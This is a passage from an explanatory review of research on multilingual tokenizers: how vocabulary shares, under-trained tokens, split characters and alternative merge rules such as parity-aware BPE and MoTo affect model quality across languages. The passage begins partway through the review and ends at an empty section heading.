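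The Unigram rows may understate that method, because the tokenizers came from Hugging Face's software, whose version is known to do worse than the original. The average could also hide harm to Hindi, Bengali and Tamil from GPT-2's rule, which cuts off their vowel signs.

### Giving small languages more of the tokenizer's text

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut found that models did worse on the languages with the least text when those languages were given a larger share of the tokenizer's sample. They rebuilt five tokenizers with equal amounts of text for the 30 languages other than English, and left the models' training text unchanged. In all five cases, average BPB rose by between 0.003 and 0.018 for the 15 languages with the smallest natural shares.

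They then built a tokenizer that reversed the order, so the languages with the least text for training the model had the most for training the tokenizer. Tamil received the largest share of the tokenizer's text. Its words took 62% fewer tokens than before, but its BPB rose by 0.267, the largest increase of any language. Bengali's rose by 0.262, Hebrew's by 0.072 and Korean's by 0.047.

The models trained on about the same total amount of text, so having less text can't explain the result. The result also doesn't look like a general effect of changing the shares. When the researchers assigned the same shares to languages at random, the average BPB still rose, but the increase was no longer mainly in languages with little text.

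They suspect that the model had too little text to learn the vectors of the added entries. A rough calculation makes this plausible. At about 25 bytes a word, 17 megabytes of Tamil contain some 700,000 words. The Zipf's law formula used for Swahili above predicts that the 10,000th most common word would occur about five times, too few for a model to learn much about it. If the tokenizer splits that word into common pieces, the model gets far more examples of each piece.

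The researchers tested several parts of this explanation. The new tokenizer needed fewer tokens for the same Tamil text, so the model had fewer Tamil tokens to learn from. Most of the models also read their text two to three times, which could lead them to memorise it. This table shows how far Tamil's BPB rose when the researchers removed each of these conditions:

| Training text | Rise in Tamil's BPB |
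|---|---|
| The original mix, read two to three times | +0.267 |
| More Tamil, to match the original number of Tamil tokens | +0.181 |
| The original proportions, with enough text to avoid repeats | +0.139 |

Having fewer tokens therefore accounts for about a third of the rise, and repetition for about half. Without repeated text, Bengali's rise shrank to 0.100 and the changes for Hebrew and Korean were close to zero. The harm also no longer fell mainly on the languages with the least text.

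Rare entries explained much less than the calculation suggests. They were hard to predict, and long Tamil tokens that appeared at most 100 times in training had a loss of 1.13 bits per byte, compared with 0.54 for tokens of similar length that appeared more than 1,000 times. But few of the tokens in the test sentences were that rare. Entries that appeared ten times or fewer in training could account for at most 13.6% of the rise.

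Most of the rise came from vocabulary entries with more training. Some Tamil tokens were identical under the old and new tokenizers and occurred about equally often in training, yet they took 1.61 times as many bits under the new one. The researchers hypothesise that longer tokens appear in fewer different contexts, and that a model that reads those contexts repeatedly may memorise them instead of learning how the tokens are used. Their experiments don't isolate this effect.

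Four of the tokenizers were built from a sample of a much larger pool of languages. On 183 languages that were not in the training mix, models with these tokenizers had a BPB 0.20 to 0.42 higher on average than models with otherwise identical tokenizers built from the 31 languages. A vocabulary entry for a Swahili word does not help a model that had no Swahili text from which to learn the entry's vector.

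### Why the studies disagree about extra entries

Limisiewicz and colleagues found that more and longer tokens for a language helped, while Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut found that they did harm. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Limisiewicz and colleagues | Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Fills in hidden tokens | Generates text |
| How allocation changed | Through the tokenization method | Through each language's share of the tokenizer's text |
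| Text for the tokenizer and the model | The same | Different proportions |
| Measure | Labelling words and judging sentences | Predicting text (BPB) |

The two studies measured different abilities, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In the earlier study, models with longer tokens were also worse at predicting hidden tokens. But that score depends on how high the model ranks the correct token, and ranking it first is harder when a language has more tokens to choose from. Bits per byte (BPB) corrects for this, so the newer result is better evidence that prediction suffered. This doesn't mean the model with extra Tamil entries would label Tamil words badly. The researchers also gave the reallocated models a multiple-choice test of cause and effect, but all their models scored close to chance.

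The match between the tokenizer's training text and the model's is probably more important. Limisiewicz and colleagues used the same text for both and greatly reduced the differences in how much text each language had, so a language with many vocabulary entries also had a fair share of the model's training. Von Rad and colleagues trained two-language models on up to 15 billion tokens per language, and fairer vocabulary allocation improved their BPB. Zhang and colleagues, who recommend a balanced sample for the tokenizer, had already made the mix of languages in the model's training text more even. The reversed tokenizer, by contrast, gave the largest share to a language that made up less than 0.1% of the model's text.

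The total amount of text can't be the whole reason. By Limisiewicz and colleagues' sampling formula, their smallest language had only 10 million characters, not much more than the roughly 6 million in Tamil's 17 megabytes. But 120,000 entries among 20 languages is only about 6,000 each, so the earlier models may have had fewer entries to learn from a similar amount of text. Differences in model size and training could also have contributed.

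The evidence supports giving a language vocabulary entries in proportion to its share of the training text, and counts against adding entries without adding text. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut recommend proportional shares as a starting point and say developers should test any departure from them. They don't claim that larger shares are always harmful, because they tested them with only one model design, one vocabulary size and one set of languages. Tamil and Bengali are low-resource only within this experiment, since both have far more text online than the researchers used, and a developer could add it.

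### Predicting a model's quality from its tokenizer

Training a model for every candidate tokenizer is expensive, so researchers have looked for a tokenizer property that predicts model performance. Lopardo and colleagues compared 29 measures of tokenizers with the scores of 159 models on 48 benchmarks in nine languages. The models were the 14 from TokSuite, 45 English models from an earlier study, and 100 new single-language models in English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic and Vietnamese.

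No measure reliably predicted the models' scores. The strongest overall correlation was 0.27, for the number of vocabulary entries that begin with a space. Nearly every measure was associated with higher scores on some tasks and lower scores on others. Once the researchers accounted for model size, the best measure explained only another 1.5% of the differences in scores. They also proposed a new measure of whether tokens resemble natural units of a language. It had a correlation of −0.85 with English scores in TokSuite, so models with less natural tokens tended to do better, but it showed no consistent link with scores in the new models.

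Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut had more success with a narrower question, which of two tokenizers would give the lower average BPB. They fitted a statistical model using nine measures of each tokenizer, including fertility and how often it splits a letter into bytes. The model chose correctly for 73.5% of pairs when each tokenizer had one value per measure, and for 89% when each measure had a separate value for each language. Always giving the more common answer would have been right for 56.5%. Training smaller language models with the same tokenizers and comparing their BPB gave the right answer for 83% to 88% of pairs.

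These findings are compatible. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut predicted BPB for models that shared one design and training text, while Lopardo and colleagues looked for a measure that would hold across different sets of models and many benchmarks. In the newer experiment, BPB also had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the models' scores on TokSuite's general-knowledge questions. And someone has to train a set of language models before the statistical model can be fitted.

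Within each language, higher fertility (more tokens per word) was associated with higher BPB on average, even after the researchers adjusted for the amount of text each model was trained on. The same adjustment removed most of the link between compression (bytes per token) and BPB. The researchers suggest that some earlier studies may have credited compression with an improvement that came from training on more text. Tamil was again an exception, as tokenizers that split its words more heavily tended to produce models with lower BPB.

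## Effects of single missing entries inside trained models

Changing a tokenizer changes thousands of vocabulary entries at once, so comparing tokenizers can't isolate the effect of a single entry. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimated that effect inside one trained model. They asked how much better a model predicts the letters "hello" when "hello" is a token than when the tokenizer splits it into "he" and "llo".

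The effect of a missing vocabulary entry on a trained model falls somewhere between its effects on a perfect model and an untrained one. In a perfect model, a missing entry doesn't change a string's probability. If "hello" should have a probability of 0.001 in some sentence, the model can give 0.001 to the single token, or 0.01 to "he" and then 0.1 to "llo". An untrained model with 32,000 entries gives each token a probability of 1 in 32,000, so a string split in two is 32,000 times less probable than a string with its own token.

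### Comparing strings on either side of the cut-off

Words with entries are more common than words without, so a model gets more training on them, and a direct comparison would mix the effect of having an entry with the effect of that extra training. Lesci and colleagues avoided this with a regression discontinuity design. Researchers can use the same method to test whether a scholarship improves later grades, by comparing students who scored just above the qualifying mark with students who scored just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, so a jump in later grades at that mark is probably due to the scholarship.

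Byte-pair encoding (BPE) provides a similar mark, because it adds strings in order and stops at a size the developer has chosen. The strings in places 31,990 and 32,010 are about equally frequent, but with a limit of 32,000 only one of them gets an entry. The researchers built a list of 320,000 entries and kept the first 32,000, so they knew which strings would have come next. They trained a model with the shortened list and measured the probability it gave to each string wherever the string occurred in unseen text. For strings within a window of 5,000 around the cut-off, they then fitted a line with a jump in it:

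average log-probability = *a* + *b* × rank + effect × entry

Here "entry" is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the others. The slope *b* captures the gradual change from more frequent to less frequent strings, and "effect" is the size of the jump at the cut-off. The method assumes nothing else changes abruptly there, which is plausible because developers choose the vocabulary size without looking at the strings near the cut-off. The estimate was stable with at least 1,000 strings on each side, and fitting curves instead of a straight line gave similar results.

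In a model with 57 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary's vectors, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings with a vocabulary entry and −10.60 for comparable strings without one. The difference of 2.88 (in natural logarithms) means that an entry made a string about 17 times as probable. With WordPiece instead of BPE, the difference was 2.51, a factor of about 12. In a model with 850 million parameters, it was about 1, a factor of 2.7, and it was much the same in a model with 340 million. The effect may therefore not keep shrinking as models grow, but the study included no model above a billion parameters.

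More training didn't remove the effect either. In the small model, it fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps and then slowly grew, even as the model got better at predicting text overall. The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000 entries. Lesci and colleagues suggest this is because strings near the 8,000-entry cut-off are more frequent, so the training data contains plenty of examples of them even when they are split into pieces.

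All the training text was English, but Lesci and colleagues argue that the effect may also hurt low-resource languages, since more of their words lack entries and models would then be less likely to produce them. This prediction is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show how large the harm would be, because a string just below the cut-off typically misses its last merge and becomes two tokens, while an Amharic word may become eight. Extra entries also don't always improve predictions in such languages, according to *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. Finally, Lesci and colleagues measured the probability of particular strings, which isn't a direct measure of how often a model answers correctly.

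### The same text in unfamiliar pieces

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, although its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) gave three trained models the same questions split in other ways, some chosen at random and some going down to single characters, in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. Earlier work had found that models handle such splits well in English. Ghosh and Jyothi used six tests in 27 languages, and the table shows each model's average score and how much of it the model lost.

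| Model | Score with the usual split | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

English was among the steadier languages, while Basque and Hungarian lost more. Longer input wasn't the main reason for the losses. On one of the tests, most of the loss remained even when the researchers used only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the usual one.

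These losses come from unfamiliar splits, so they don't measure how much heavy splitting harms a model that has seen it throughout training. The study's main results also leave out the languages with the heaviest splitting (Tamil, Telugu, Bengali and six others), because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, which leaves few alternatives to test. Ghosh and Jyothi add that they can't separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of the amount of training text.

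Further training on English questions split into tokens in up to 30 different ways raised Qwen3's average score on a multilingual science test from 78.3% to 81.8%. Random splits lowered its score by 8.5% before this training and 8.6% after, so the training did not make the model less dependent on the usual split.

### Entries the model has hardly seen

A vocabulary entry helps only if it appears often enough in the model's training data. Researchers call entries that almost never appear there "under-trained tokens", or "glitch tokens" when they make a model behave erratically.

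*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searched about two dozen open models for under-trained vocabulary entries. Entries that never occur in training end up with similar vectors, so the study looked for vectors that resembled those of known unused entries or had stayed close to zero. It then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary. An entry failed if the model gave it a probability below 1% even when the prompt made repetition the obvious continuation. Typically between 0.1% and 1% of the whole vocabulary failed, or roughly 130 to 1,300 entries in a vocabulary of 128,000. In commercial models of the time, such entries could cause invented text, endless repetition or a failure to distinguish the input from an incorrect copy.

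Training the tokenizer and the model on different text seems to be a major cause of under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers used the same data for both, had 10 confirmed cases. OLMo 7B, which has the same tokenizer but different training data, had 178. The two models differ in other ways too, but Land and Bartolo found the same pattern in other models that reused another model's tokenizer.

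Many of the failing entries were not English. In Llama 2 they were mostly long words from other languages, and in Qwen1.5 they included archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that don't appear in normal text. The direct harm is probably small, since strings that are rare in training tend to be rare in what people type. It could be larger for a language that is well represented in the tokenizer's training text but nearly absent from the model's training text.

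*MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers for Indian languages that shared the first 90% of their entries. One filled the remaining 10% with more word parts, and the other with sequences of several words. Models trained with the second had far fewer entries that looked under-trained, which suggests that the last word parts a tokenizer adds are often too rare to be worth including. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) notes that developers seldom identify under-trained entries. One possible workaround, proposed in *GlitchPatch* (2026), is to split the affected text into other tokens, which leaves the model unchanged.

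### Characters split across several tokens

Land and Bartolo left out entries that hold only part of a character, because they couldn't write such entries into a normal prompt. These entries matter mainly outside the Latin alphabet. To write a Devanagari letter that has no entry of its own, a model has to produce two or three tokens in the right order, and a wrong token can leave bytes that don't form any character. Software usually shows a replacement symbol in place of those bytes, often a question mark in a black diamond.

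Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, proved that any vocabulary with such partial entries can produce invalid text, because a partial entry is invalid by itself and a model could generate only that token. This applies to tokenizers that start from bytes, such as those of GPT and Qwen, and to those that use bytes only as a fallback, such as Gemma's. The proof does not show that the error is common.

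Some garbled text comes from the surrounding software. A program that displays each token as it arrives may try to show part of a letter, even if the model then completes the letter correctly. Firestone and colleagues found this bug in several widely used programs for running models. In their example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits several letters of a Sanskrit word in Devanagari, while Qwen3's doesn't split any letters in two Serbian words in Cyrillic, so only the Sanskrit needs special handling. They also tested SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a grammar. An older version that worked with whole characters crashed on all 100 requests for an emoji, while a version that worked with bytes never crashed.

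In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a 355-million-parameter model on Japanese, Korean, Chinese and some English to see how well models learn to assemble characters. Its vocabulary had only 8,000 entries, so it had to write many characters as bytes. Its general ability to predict text levelled off after about 2.1 billion tokens, while its ability to form valid characters did so after about 4.2 billion.

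Producing the right character was harder than producing a valid one. Given a sentence and the first bytes of the next character, the fully trained model completed the intended character 60.3% of the time. In 51 of the failures, the model gave the correct ending a higher probability than the one it wrote. It wrote the wrong one because it chose one byte at a time and took the most common continuation of the first byte. A filter that blocks invalid bytes would not prevent this, because the wrong character is also valid.

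Moon and colleagues ran similar tests on ten open models. Qwen3.5 9B produced valid text in 89.8% of cases but the intended character in only 0.5%, while the older Llama 2 7B produced valid text in 33.9% and the intended character in 33.1%. Larger vocabularies seem to leave models with less practice at spelling characters out in bytes. The prompts stopped in the middle of a character, and a model with an entry for the whole character would normally never need to finish one that way, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary writing. The study also covers only East Asian scripts, and none of these experiments measured how often garbled letters appear in everyday Amharic, Burmese or Hindi output.

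Tokens that contain only part of a character may also be less reliable as input. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, argue that these tokens depend heavily on their neighbours and become fragile in unfamiliar combinations. In a few cases, a tokenizer can't represent a character at all. *TokEval* describes three tokenizers trained only on English that lacked some of the 256 byte values because the software included only bytes that occurred in the sample.

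### Good spelling in languages a model barely knows

Splitting letters into bytes doesn't always make a model worse at handling those letters. Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025), in *EXECUTE*, asked models to spell words and to insert, delete, replace or swap letters and words. The main test covers eight languages, with instructions in English and four worked examples per task. Amharic averaged 7.7 tokens per word and English 1.3, yet Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.4% in Amharic and 75.2% in English.

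The researchers then tried Tamazight and Santali, two low-resource languages whose scripts the tokenizers also split into bytes. They also altered the English test in two ways, once by replacing each Latin letter with an Amharic one, as in a cipher, and once by keeping the Latin letters but feeding them in as single bytes. These are Llama 3.3's scores:

| Text | Insert a letter | Swap letters | Insert a word | Average of all 12 tasks |
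|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 97.8% | 93.7% | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| Tamazight | 97.8% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Santali | 98.2% | 92.8% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| English in Amharic letters | 98.6% | 98.3% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| English as single bytes | 20.9% | 29.0% | 1.4% | 39.4% |
| Ordinary English | 13.5% | 12.7% | 96.6% | 75.2% |

Edman and colleagues suggest that models do well in Amharic because they have learned so little of the language. Adding "b" after every "e" in "there" gives "thebreb", but a model trained on vast amounts of English tends to write a real word instead. This tendency is much weaker in Amharic, so the model follows the instruction.

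The experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it. Writing English in Amharic letters hides the words from the model, but it also creates separate tokens for every letter, which could be enough to make the tasks easier. Splitting English into single bytes should have separated the two explanations, but the model had rarely seen English in that form and often produced strange capital letters, extra spaces or endless repetition. The advantage of Amharic letters also depends on the model. Qwen2.5 7B scored 41.9% with Amharic letters and 62.1% in English, and the 32-billion-parameter version also did slightly worse with Amharic letters.

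A model can score well on these tasks without understanding the text. It can move the second symbol to the fourth place whatever the symbols mean, and Llama had its best average on enciphered English, which it presumably couldn't read. Edman and colleagues therefore recommend using the test alongside tests of comprehension.

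## Other rules for building the vocabulary

Temperature sampling gives small languages more influence by changing the text that byte-pair encoding (BPE) counts. Researchers have also tried changing the rule that decides which strings become vocabulary entries. Some rules divide the entries among languages in advance, some change how BPE picks each merge, and others replace the bytes that merging starts from. Several make splitting much more equal across languages, but their effect on accuracy is smaller and varies between studies.

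### Dividing the entries in advance

Early methods combined several vocabularies. *Improving Multilingual Models with Language-Clustered Vocabularies* (2020), by Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google, grouped languages with similar vocabularies, trained a separate vocabulary for each group and merged the results. Related languages could still share entries, but they no longer competed with every other language for space. This raised scores by 2.9 points on a multilingual question-answering test and by 2.1 points on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another, without adding parameters to the model.

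VoCap, a method from 2021, estimates how many vocabulary entries each language needs. It measures how much better a simple statistical model predicts a language's text as that language's vocabulary grows, and gives the next entries to the language that gains most, with extra weight for languages with more text. A 500,000-entry vocabulary built with VoCap slowed training because the model had to score every entry for each prediction, so the model was changed to score only some of the entries at a time.

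Meta's XLM-V (2023) combined the two ideas in a vocabulary of about a million entries. It beat XLM-R, which has 250,000, by 11.2 points at finding names in African languages and by 5.8 points on an inference test in indigenous languages of the Americas. But a million entries with 768 numbers each take 768 million parameters, several times as many as the rest of the model. Because XLM-V also has four times as many entries as XLM-R, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from dividing them better.

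### Parity-aware byte-pair encoding

Parity-aware BPE, the method of Foroutan and colleagues, keeps the vocabulary the same size and changes which text counts at each merge. It needs training text with language labels and a small set of translated sentences. For each merge, the program goes through four steps:

1. It counts how many tokens each language currently needs for the translated sentences.
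2. It picks the language that needs the most.
3. It finds the most frequent adjacent pair in that language's training text.
4. It joins this pair wherever it occurs, in all languages.

Suppose that English currently needs 100 tokens for the translated sentences and Swahili needs 180. These are the most frequent pairs in each language's training text:

| Pair | Times in English | Times in Swahili | Total |
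|---|---|---|---|
| in + g | 9,000 | 20 | 9,020 |
| wa + tu | 10 | 400 | 410 |

Ordinary BPE chooses the merge with the largest total saving, so it joins "in + g". Parity-aware BPE chooses the merge with the largest saving in the Swahili column, so it joins "wa + tu", which shortens the training text by 410 tokens instead of 9,020. If *watu* occurs three times in the translated sentences, Swahili now needs 177 tokens. That is still more than English needs, so the next merge is also chosen for Swahili. A language can receive as many merges as it needs to catch up, however little text it has.

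Sometimes a language can't catch up because merges normally can't cross spaces. Once all its words are single tokens, the program would keep picking that language without improving its compression. One variant prevents this by limiting the share of recent merges that can go to one language. The limit was about one in 15 in an experiment with 30 languages. A hybrid variant makes the first half of the merges by the ordinary rule and the second half by the new one. For developers without translated text, a third variant uses a target compression rate for each language.

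### The Gini coefficient

To measure how equal the results are, Foroutan and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Here each language's "income" is its cost, the average number of tokens it needs for a translated sentence. The coefficient takes the difference in cost between every two languages, averages these differences, and divides by twice the average cost:

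Gini = sum of |cost of *i* − cost of *j*| over all *i* and *j* ÷ (2 × *n*² × average cost)

Both *i* and *j* run through all *n* languages, so the sum includes each pair twice and each language paired with itself. If English needs 10 tokens and Burmese 30, the differences add up to 0 + 20 + 20 + 0 = 40, and the Gini coefficient is 40 ÷ (2 × 4 × 20) = 0.25. If both needed 30 tokens, the coefficient would be 0, although Burmese speakers would be no better off.

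The coefficient can also be low even when one language has a clear advantage over all the others. If ten languages each need 24% more tokens than English, the coefficient is only 0.016, because those ten all need the same number of tokens.

Some studies calculate the Gini coefficient from tokens per byte instead of tokens per sentence, which can reverse the ranking of tokenizers. Altıntaş and Raffel calculated both for tokenizers trained on the same mix of languages. Parity-aware BPE was more equal across languages than ordinary BPE per sentence (0.011 against 0.047), but less equal per byte (0.092 against 0.071). A tokenizer that turns every byte into a token scores 0 per byte, which means perfect equality, but it needs 2.38 times as many tokens for the same sentences in one language as in another. The per-sentence figure is therefore the better guide to what users pay for the same content.

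### What parity-aware merging changes

In their main comparison, Foroutan and colleagues trained tokenizers with 128,000 entries on 30 languages. The new rule lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007, and the average sentence still took about 36 tokens. With 60 languages, the coefficient fell less, from 0.144 to 0.083, and sentences took about 5% more tokens.

Changing the rule lowered the coefficient more than balancing the text did. On another collection of web text in 30 languages, training ordinary BPE on equal numbers of documents per language lowered it from 0.067 to 0.051, while the new rule lowered it to 0.027 on the unbalanced text. Using only 100 translated sentences to guide the merges achieved most of the improvement. But the sentences used to guide the merges and those used to test the result both came from FLORES+, so the method may look better than it would on other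 text.

The researchers trained three-billion-parameter models with ordinary BPE and the hybrid variant to compare their accuracy. Across 12 benchmarks, the hybrid scored higher in 14 of 22 languages and lower in six, but nearly all the differences were within the margin of error. It averaged 36.2% over all languages, compared with 36.0% for ordinary BPE and about 31% for guessing. Both models scored close to guessing in Bengali and Tamil, so the benchmarks could hardly have detected a gain or loss in those languages. The results for text prediction were clearer. A few languages had much higher loss per byte than the rest with ordinary BPE, but none did with the parity-aware tokenizers.

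### Separate tokenizers in one model

MoTo, short for "mixture of tokenizers", gives each language its own BPE tokenizer. Altıntaş and Raffel trained 21 of them, with 8,000 entries each, and combined the entries into one list. Entries with the same spelling share one position in the list and one vector, which reduced the total from 168,000 to 119,716. A document's language label determines which tokenizer splits it.

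Each tokenizer can also have its own rules for cutting text before the merges. The French tokenizer keeps *l'école* (the school) together, so it can become a single token, whereas rules designed for English cut the word at the apostrophe.

The researchers also tried turning the combined list into one ordinary BPE tokenizer, but models did worse with it. One problem is that common French pieces can accidentally match parts of English words. The French tokenizer splits "unexpected" into "une", "x", "pec" and "ted", because *une* is the French word for "a".

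In a small experiment, models had to add numbers written as words, such as "eight hundred and forty-five" and "five hundred and forty-five", in 21 languages. Every language had the same sums, so none had more data than another. MoTo scored highest on average with only 1,999 entries, ahead of ordinary BPE with 42,000. The ordinary tokenizers did much worse in seven languages, including Hungarian and Italian, which can write a large number as one long word. So equal data alone doesn't make a shared tokenizer suit every language.

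For their main test, Altıntaş and Raffel trained models with a billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary's vectors. MoTo beat Llama 3's tokenizer in 18 of 21 languages. Languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Farsi and Chinese, gained most, along with Turkish and Vietnamese. Ordinary BPE trained on the same 21 languages also beat Llama 3's tokenizer in most of them, so part of MoTo's gain comes from training the tokenizer on the languages the model will read. MoTo split the languages about as equally as ordinary BPE did, with a per-sentence Gini coefficient of 0.045 against 0.047, but it used more tokens per sentence, averaging 35.9 against 33.7.

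The gains are hard to interpret because the researchers trained only one model per tokenizer and used the same number of tokens for each. MoTo needs fewer tokens than Llama 3's tokenizer in every language except English, so its model was trained on more text in those languages. It predicted text about as well as the model using Llama 3's tokenizer in most languages and clearly better only in Farsi.

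MoTo also depends on knowing the text's language. When the researchers assigned tokenizers to training documents at random, accuracy fell by 5.2 points on average and by 12.9 points in Farsi. Identifying the language automatically worked even on mixed text. On Farsi questions containing some English, the model scored 72% when a program identified the language of each question, compared with 70% with the Farsi tokenizer and 33% with the English one.

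MoTo gives each language the same number of entries, although languages need different numbers to reach equal token counts. The equal split didn't harm the smaller languages here, perhaps because each had at least two billion tokens of training text. Tamil and Bengali had far less in the experiment where a larger tokenizer share did harm.

### Looking for word parts first

BPE finds common strings and decides which ones deserve an entry in a single process. Ali, Ochieng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Core Tokenizer*, separate the two. Their program first scales the word counts so that small languages carry more weight. It then looks for parts that many words share, using a principle called minimum description length:

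total length = length of the list of parts + length of the text written with those parts

A list of whole words makes the encoded text short but the list long, and a list of single letters does the opposite. The Swahili prefix *wa-* is worth keeping because it takes little space in the list and occurs in many words. The program also looks for points in a word where many different letters could follow, since these often mark the end of a word part. It then sorts the parts into prefixes, stems and suffixes.

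It then fills the vocabulary by joining parts that often occur side by side, much as BPE joins letters, so a frequent word made of several parts can still become one token. To split new text, it picks the combination with the fewest tokens and uses bytes for anything it can't otherwise represent.

Ali and colleagues trained tokenizers with 200,000 entries on 104 languages. Their own tokenizer needed 2.0 tokens per word, compared with 2.2 for BPE, 2.7 for parity-aware BPE and 2.9 for Unigram, and it cut words at known boundaries between word parts more often than the others did. Its splitting was no more equal across languages than BPE's, with a Gini coefficient of 0.134 for both. Parity-aware BPE was the least equal, at 0.156. These coefficients are per byte, which puts parity-aware BPE at a disadvantage, but its high number of tokens per word suggests it did work less well on this text.

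The researchers then trained a small model with each tokenizer on the same text and tested it on four benchmarks. The best version of their method averaged 34.3%, ahead of BPE (32.8%), Unigram (32.5%) and parity-aware BPE (32.3%). The largest gains over BPE were in Thai (6.7 points), Japanese (4.9) and Chinese (4.1), which are all written without spaces between words. Russian lost 0.9 points. The researchers pretrained only one model per tokenizer, so they acknowledge that some of the 1.5-point average gain over BPE could be chance.

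Languages with very little training text didn't benefit. The researchers divided the languages into quarters by amount of training text and compared scores on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. Scores rose by 1.95 to 2.58 points in three of the quarters but fell by 0.07 points in the quarter with the least text. A model apparently needs enough examples of the better pieces before it can use them.

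Results from two other versions of the method support the same conclusion. Giving all languages equal weight lowered the average score by 1.2 points compared with giving small languages only some extra weight. The version with the fewest tokens per word scored no better than BPE.

### Starting from something other than bytes

Sander Land and Catherine Arnett's *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) replaces UTF-8 with an encoding that removes the disadvantage of letters that take several bytes. Every character, whether Latin or Devanagari, starts as two tokens, one for its script and type (such as Devanagari letter) and one for its place within that group. A further rule stops merges from joining part of one character to another, which prevents vocabulary entries that contain fragments of letters. Land and Arnett report that their tokenizers compress text about as well as ordinary BPE. Merges still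 follow frequency, however, so a language with little text will still get few whole words. Altıntaş and Raffel suggest that MoTo could also use this encoding.

Miletić and colleagues replace each language's script with the International Phonetic Alphabet, which writes the sounds of all languages with roughly 200 symbols. Words that sound alike in Greek and English can then share vocabulary entries. They trained 32 tokenizers on ordinary text, trained a counterpart to each on phonetic text with the same settings, and then compared the best of each kind.

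The phonetic tokenizer split text into longer pieces on average and had a lower Gini coefficient, although this was again measured per byte. The largest improvements were in Greek, Hebrew, Burmese and Amharic, whose scripts were missing from the tokenizers' training text. The phonetic tokenizer could split them better because it already had the phonetic symbols. English, German, French, Spanish, Polish and Russian did slightly worse on most measures.

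Miletić and colleagues trained models with 240 million parameters and tested them on XNLI and on recognising paraphrases. On average, the phonetic models scored about the same as the ordinary ones, though they did better in Greek and slightly worse in Thai and Chinese.

The main drawback is that a model trained on phonetic text can't write in normal spelling. Converting sounds back into letters is ambiguous, and the researchers know of no public tool that does it for many languages. Converting text into sounds also causes errors. For example, the program they used gives "live" the same pronunciation as a verb and as an adjective.

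MYTE (2024) learns a list of word parts for each language and gives them short byte codes. Burmese text then takes nearly 70% fewer bytes than in UTF-8, but Vietnamese and Chinese texts shrink by only about 1%. The model still reads one byte at a time, so its sequences are much longer than with BPE.

### Four methods on the same text

These studies used different languages, models and tests, so their results are hard to compare directly. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same text in English and ten languages spoken in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Tamil. It compared BPE, parity-aware BPE and MYTE, with about 90,000 entries or word parts each, and the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which has no vocabulary and groups bytes into patches. The average token premium in the table is the number of tokens,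 bytes or patches the other ten languages need on average, relative to English.

| | BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient (per sentence) | 0.220 | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.212 |
| Average token premium | 1.73 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 2.87 |
| Training time (hours on eight H200 chips) | 68 | 87 | 300 | 160 |
| English: practical reasoning | 72.3 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| English: completing sentences | 54.4 | 53.2 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
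| English: science questions | 28.4 | 26.2 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| Several languages: inference (XNLI) | 40.6 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 36.3 |
| Several languages: cause and effect | 61.0 | 58.7 | 54.9 | 53.3 |
| Several languages: story endings | 57.2 | 56.7 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 12.8 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 11.7 |

Parity-aware BPE split text by far the most equally across languages. For the five languages with related South and Southeast Asian scripts (Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai), it lowered the average premium from 2.18 to 1.22. But the model trained with it scored below the one trained with ordinary BPE on all eight tests. Some of these gaps are small, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the individual results are uncertain, but none of them suggests that more equal splitting improves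 accuracy.

Foroutan and colleagues found no such pattern, perhaps because they used the hybrid variant and a more even mix of languages. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 90% of the sentences in the model's training text were in English, and about 10,000 out of 100 million were in Lao. The model may have seen many of the new Lao entries too rarely to learn them. That can't fully explain the result, because parity-aware BPE also trailed in translation, even though the models had trained on an additional 4 to 13 million sentence pairs per language for that task.

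MYTE was best at inference and translation, but took more than four times as long to train as BPE and did much worse on most of the other tests. Lee and colleagues report the same conclusions from a second set of models trained on equal numbers of tokens. BLT shows that removing the vocabulary doesn't by itself make languages equal. Where it ends a patch depends on how hard the next byte is to predict, and the small model that makes these predictions was trained on little text in languages such as Lao.

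Lee and colleagues recommend parity-aware BPE as the default for Southeast Asian languages because it makes token counts much more equal across languages without raising the total much. But ordinary BPE scored higher on most of their tasks, so it looks like the better choice for a developer who cares mainly about accuracy.

### What English and other languages give up

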